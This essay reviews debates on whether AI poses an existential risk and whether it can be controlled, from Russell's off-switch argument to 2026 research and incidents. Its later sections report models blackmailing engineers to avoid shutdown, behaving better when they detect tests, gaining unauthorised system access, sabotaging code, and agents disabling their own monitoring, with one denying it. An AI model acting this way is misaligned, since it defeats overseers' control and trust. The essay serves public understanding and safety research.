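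Tegmark asked Pogue to imagine running a hydroelectric plant and finding an anthill in the area it was about to flood. The ants would drown, though nobody hated them, because their goals conflicted with those of more powerful beings. He compared King Midas's wish, which turned his food and then his daughter to gold, to a machine that does exactly what people tell it. He also worried that whoever built the first superhuman AI would gain huge power without anyone having voted for them. He granted that the machines people feared did not exist, and might not for 20, 50 or 100 years.

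Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, answered this kind of worry in March 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield's list of steps that would have to happen first: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand its own workings, it turns itself into a superintelligence, it starts consuming resources, and nobody shuts it down. If any step fails, there is no apocalypse. This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but the conclusion depends on how likely each step is, and neither man gave probabilities. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five happening would still be about 33 percent.

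Shermer also argued that AI was developing slowly enough to leave "plenty of time" for safeguards. That was reasonable in 2017 but is much less convincing now. The same issue carried Marcus's article on the pronoun test, which machines passed in under three years.

His appeal to history is weaker. He wrote that apocalyptic predictions have a "zero percent historical success rate", but nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The record shows that people are prone to predicting doom, which is a reason to examine any new prediction closely, but it can't show that the risk is small.

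Shermer's remaining objection was that doomsayers imagine AI with human drives, such as a desire to dominate. In Tegmark's analogy, the dam builders drown the ants without any such desire. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to a differently worded version of this objection adds that AI safety researchers constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines.

Nir Eisikovits of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston objected instead to the comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, in *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, which the magazine reprinted from The Conversation in 2023. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people, and the atomic bombs of 1945 probably more than 200,000. He wrote that AI was "simply nowhere near" doing such damage, because it carried out specific tasks and could not plan the many steps of a disaster. Tegmark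 had already answered the point about damage by noting how hard it would have been to explain the danger of nuclear weapons in 1925. The point about planning is out of date, as the agents' work on freelance projects and the Navier-Stokes problem shows.

Eisikovits did not put present harms first either. He thought scams, deepfakes and biased decisions were big problems but "hardly cataclysmic". He worried more that people who leave decisions to algorithms will get worse at making them. He also expected recommendation engines to make lucky accidents rarer, and students to lose practice in critical thinking if ChatGPT ended writing assignments.

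### What the researchers' 5 percent means

In January 2024 many news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the magazine's report on the survey behind this figure, gives reasons for caution. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. Half of them gave a probability of 5 percent or more, but the question covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers do not show how likely they thought extinction alone was.

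Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey because many questions took the doomer's point of view and some told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. If other doubters also declined, the sample overrepresents researchers who worry about AI. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts receives funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

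These are good reasons to distrust the 5 percent, but they don't show that the true figure is lower, so the magazine's headline goes further than the article supports. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and that doubt applies equally to those who answered zero. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that there is still no scientific way to determine the odds.

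A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still spend little time worrying about it. Ananya Karanam of University College London, who helped analyze the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, found that most were occupied with tangible problems rather than extinction.

### RAND's attempt to rule it out

Van Erven had asked for a mechanism, and a team at RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, went looking for one. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, described the project. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. A collapse of civilisation did not count. (Vermeer dates the Center for AI Safety's statement to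 2024, a year late.)

Nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease could come closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly 100 percent, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

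The third scenario was heating the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but some industrial gases are far more potent and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the plastic people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

RAND's team was franker in its full report, calling the gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" in passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though they could not see what AI would add to the plan. They could not rule out the pathogens either.

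Vermeer argued in Scientific American that it would be "very hard" for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after humans were gone. He thought someone might plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident. He still opposed shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

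*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that Vermeer chose the wrong threshold. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The comparison is incomplete, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. But the objection is sound, because Vermeer's team left out every existential risk short of extinction, and an AI that ruled over living people would not need to be able to run without them.

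### Reporting on present harm

The magazine's March 2026 special report, *Life in the age of AI*, is about how people already use the technology. Its introduction, *Inside the new AI world order*, warns that "the harms will scale faster than the benefits" and does not mention extinction. Several of the report's articles are favourable, though, including ones on a doctor whose AI takes notes while he listens to patients, a teacher who finds that AI makes classrooms fairer, and a civil rights lawyer who uses it to sort through evidence.

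Schellmann (2026) interviewed nurses for *AI enters the exam room*, an article on hospitals. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to follow protocol and give her intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug instead. This is Hart's account, as the hospital would not discuss the case. It fits Eisikovits's worry about people handing over their judgement, although Hart used his own.

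Other cases have more than one source. In 2023 UC Davis Health introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, and called it "transformational". Nurses found its alerts vague. The hospital dropped it after about a year and confirmed to Scientific American that it had no clear advantage over existing monitors. In evaluations, a widely used sepsis program from the company Epic was substantially less accurate than marketed. Epic says the program has improved outcomes in clinical settings and that a second version works better. Hospitals often have to validate such tools themselves because no single organization does it for them. The editors described this efficacy problem in 2023.

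The special report also supports some of the items on Bender and Hanna's list. Middle-school students in New Hampshire used AI to remove classmates' clothes in photographs, and *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* explains that convincing fakes have become faster and cheaper to make. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who found racial bias in algorithms used in patient care, told Schellmann that such algorithms screen 100 million to 150 million people a year. A Swedish payments company boasted that its AI did the work of 700 people, but its chief executive later admitted to overdoing it and said the company would start bringing people back. This matches only half of what Bender and Hanna described, because the magazine does not give the new wages. The editors' warning about traffic accidents looks less apt now, given Waymo's own crash figures.

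Experts' worries are less neatly divided than those of the magazine's guest authors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, with only 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power, with 23.5 percent. Either could be a present harm or a step toward a catastrophe, depending on how bad it gets.

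Vermeer thought safety research was worth funding even if extinction never becomes a serious threat, because the same precautions also reduce smaller, more certain harms. This is true of some harms. The hospital algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients because its designers had built it to predict costs, the same kind of mistake Midas made with his wish. But research on AI's goals will not stop a student from making a deepfake of a classmate or an employer from underpaying workers. Those harms call for enforced laws, which is closer to what the editors asked for in 2023.

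## Whether advanced AI can be kept under human control

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, but not why it would try. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested a reason in June 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He worried about a machine that becomes extremely good at pursuing a goal slightly different from the one people had in mind. He thought Hollywood's idea of machines that spontaneously turn evil was "just silly".

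### Russell's off switch

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

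Russell proposed that people stop giving machines fixed goals. He said a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them by watching what people choose. A robot built this way benefits from a working off switch, because its owner will press the switch only to prevent something the owner doesn't want.

Suppose the robot thinks a plan has an 80 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20 percent chance of losing the owner 20. If it goes ahead regardless, the average gain is 4 points. If it lets an owner who knows whether the plan is good stop it, it avoids the loss and the average gain rises to 8. But if the robot expects the owner to choose wrongly more than a third of the time, it does better by ignoring the switch.

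Russell acknowledged that people are irrational and inconsistent, that their values conflict, and that some of them are "just plain evil". He still thought the problem was solvable, and that there were "probably decades" to plan for superintelligence. A decade has passed since then, and forecasters no longer agree that superintelligence is at least another decade away.

### Zador and LeCun's reply

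The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in September 2019 on the magazine's former blog network. They argued that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. In their view, intelligence is only a means to a goal and doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do". Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI never went through. They also thought that takeover stories distract people from more likely harms, as Bender and Hanna later argued.

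They did not mention Russell, and their article does not answer his argument, which does not depend on instinct. Russell pointed this out when LeCun shared the article online, in an exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person has a small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

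LeCun replied that this would matter only if people were smart enough to build a superintelligence and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. He said designers could build in safeguards and add more as problems appeared. If those failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second AI solely to stop it. Zador added that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, because they fight back, and that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

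Despite the insults, Russell and LeCun agreed on some points by the end. Russell never claimed that anyone would build a drive to dominate into AI, and LeCun granted that good goals are hard to design. They disagreed about whether people will find and fix mistakes in a powerful machine's goals before it does irreversible harm. LeCun cited Facebook as an example of a repair because it had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks. Russell thought the same example showed that capable people do put the wrong goal into a powerful system. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not, given the stakes.

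Russell was right about the mathematics, but his model can't show how likely anyone is to build such a robot. LeCun's answer relied on developers being careful, which was hard to check in 2019 but is easier now.

### Hunt's two arguments

Tamlyn Hunt, who works on philosophy and neuroscience at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that no off switch would help. His first article, Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, appeared in May 2023. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

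1. AI will soon reach AGI and will then improve itself without human help, much as Google's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than anyone in nine hours.
2. Self-improvement will produce a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence will anticipate every defence, including the off switch, and will be able to manipulate people.
4. People will therefore be unable to control it.
5. None of this requires consciousness, since a nuclear bomb can kill millions without any.

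Hunt concluded that AI is dangerous whether or not it is conscious and that governments should stop development of any model more powerful than GPT-4, by force if necessary.

Kenneth Silber, who fact-checked the article, published his doubts in *The Specter of Conscious Machines* (Splice Today, 2023). He had flagged the bomb comparison as insufficient, because a bomb can't outwit people into setting it off. The article then gained text on how AI might cause a nuclear explosion, but Silber still asked why an AI without consciousness would want anything. He asked readers to imagine being offered a promotion, a raise and dinners with glamorous partners, on condition that they spend the rest of their lives in a dreamless coma. Most people would refuse, so he thought wanting things seems to depend on being able to experience them.

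Silber was right about the bomb, but Russell had already supplied the missing argument. The coffee robot can disable its off switch without having feelings, as long as its program picks whichever action is most likely to get the coffee, just as a chess program protects its king without caring about it. Silber let Hunt's claims about control stand because they could be defended as opinion and speculation.

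Hunt went further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, written after the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023:

1. AI is improving exponentially. Once it reaches AGI, it will build ever smarter AI and become a superintelligence "essentially overnight", a jump that Hunt calls "foom".
2. Nobody can fully explain or predict even today's AI, so safeguards can only ever be probabilistic, meaning likely to work but never certain.
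3. A superintelligence will exploit any gap in them, however small.
4. The safeguards will therefore fail.
5. Safety research encourages companies to keep building, because they assume that someone will find a solution in time.
6. Safety research therefore enables the danger, and the whole world should pause the development of the most advanced models.

When Hunt raised the need for near-perfect safeguards with Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, Leike answered that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only "good enough" and "not good enough", and that the bar depends on how the technology develops. Hunt then asked what would happen if foom, an overnight jump in AI's abilities, came before there were strong safeguards. "You already know the answer to this question," Leike said. He seems to have accepted that such a jump would be a disaster, so the main dispute is over how fast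 AI will improve. If it improves gradually, people can find a gap in the safeguards while the AI is still too weak to do much with it.

Hunt also wondered whether foom had already happened, citing reports about an OpenAI project called Q*. It had not. Two years later, the best AI agent on the market completed only 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects, and it would probably have done better if a superintelligence had existed since late 2023. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.

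That is fast, but it isn't overnight. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in early 2026 in *Alignment is not solved* that recursive self-improvement "has begun", with Claude writing almost all of the research code. He expected the transition to an automated researcher to be "pretty continuous". Hunt's 2023 guess that self-improvement was at most "a few years away" has therefore held up, at least in this limited sense, but his guess about its speed has not. One likely reason is that AlphaZero's games always had a clear result, whereas some research tasks are difficult to score. Leike said his team had made little progress on these "hard fuzzy tasks". He also warned that progress could become much faster as AI takes over more of the research.

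Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose 2022 paper Hunt used for his second premise, did not share Hunt's conclusion. Yampolskiy thought safety work might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1 percent to maybe 2 percent, while Hunt thought a rise from 1 in a trillion to 2 in a trillion was more likely.

Yampolskiy's odds support Hunt's argument. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds a superintelligence and a 99 percent chance that it then escapes control, the overall risk is 49.5 percent. If safety research lowers the chance of escape to 98 percent but encourages companies enough to raise the chance of building one to 51 percent, the overall risk rises slightly, to about 50 percent. But if the research could cut the chance of escape from 50 percent to 25, a one-point rise in the chance of building a superintelligence would hardly matter. Hunt's conclusion therefore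 depends on safety research achieving almost nothing. He did have some evidence that safety research encourages companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded to make AI safer and are now racing to build the most powerful models.

### Arvan's argument about testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (January 2025), he called alignment "a fool's errand." He argued that people can put an LLM in an unlimited number of situations, but researchers can test only a few, and they can't safely test the most important one, in which the LLM really has power over humanity.

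He compared an LLM that learns to tell people the truth with one that learns to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date both behave the same way, so no test can tell them apart. He argued that looking inside the model doesn't help either, because researchers can inspect it in only a limited number of situations. In the academic paper behind the article, published in *AI & Society*, he argued that for every aligned rule, infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same evidence, and concluded that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

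Arvan is right that finite testing can't prove an LLM aligned, but people rely on many things that testing can't prove safe either. All the evidence for gravity also fits a law under which gravity stops next year. A friend who has kept every promise may be following a rule to keep them only until Tuesday, and no engineer can test an aircraft in every possible wind.

His stronger claim, about probability, doesn't follow, because he treats every possible rule as equally likely to come out of training. By the same reasoning, a network trained to add numbers should almost never get a new sum right, since infinitely many rules fit its training examples and give wrong answers everywhere else. In practice, networks often do well on examples they have never seen, so training must favour some rules over others.

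Arvan could better reply that an AI model, unlike gravity, can detect when it is being observed. Training could easily favour the simple rule "behave well during tests". According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Anthropic's misalignment tests found Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be 0 percent misaligned, but the model had recognised that it was being tested and behaved much better when it did. Leike thinks this effect is minor compared with the real improvement. When his colleagues removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more alert to tests, the model also became less misaligned.

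Arvan answered that society doesn't rely on inspecting people's minds to trust them. It uses police, armies and social practices to reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour, and he thought only similar measures could make LLMs "adequately aligned". This concedes a good deal, because "adequately" is close to Leike's "good enough". Arvan's own argument also counts against his answer, since an LLM that would obey the police only until it was stronger than them would still pass every test. Deterrence works on people partly because no individual can overpower everyone else, but a superintelligence might be able to.

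### Training and misbehaviour in 2026

The best evidence that alignment training can generalise beyond its examples comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested older Claude models in fictional situations where the model could pursue its goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

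They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although these conversations were much less like the test, they worked as well as the best test-like examples and used about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training only on test-like situations had brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

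These results count against the idea that safety research achieves almost nothing. So does Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), in which Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. For all ten, it found fixes that improved benchmark scores without making the models less capable. Arvan could fairly reply that a model that had only learned to pass tests would also score better.

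Russell had predicted that machines would resist being switched off, and in the blackmail tests some did. But Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which left the models to fall back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Zador and LeCun were right that AI has no evolved survival instinct, but they did not consider that it might learn similar behaviour from what people have written.

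Later evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods carry over and others don't. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models failed in new ways under test, including by sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

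Some of the misbehaviour happened outside fictional tests. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. In the first three it reported, the company had deliberately removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration then gave them access to the internet. Competent people had a sensible reason to remove the safeguards, and the internet access was a mistake, which is one answer to LeCun's question of why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. The fourth incident dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the records.

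Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". This willingness is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than the blackmail was.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Later that month it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). People found these problems and could respond to them, as LeCun expected. But none of these agents was a superintelligence,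 so the incidents can't show that people would respond to one in time.

Researchers who are fairly happy with today's models also distinguish them from future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Leike described current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Doing so is already getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

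Leike wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people can still follow it, and leave it the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. People would have to trust that AI more than they trust themselves, and they would base that trust on the kind of finite testing that Arvan thinks can never justify it.
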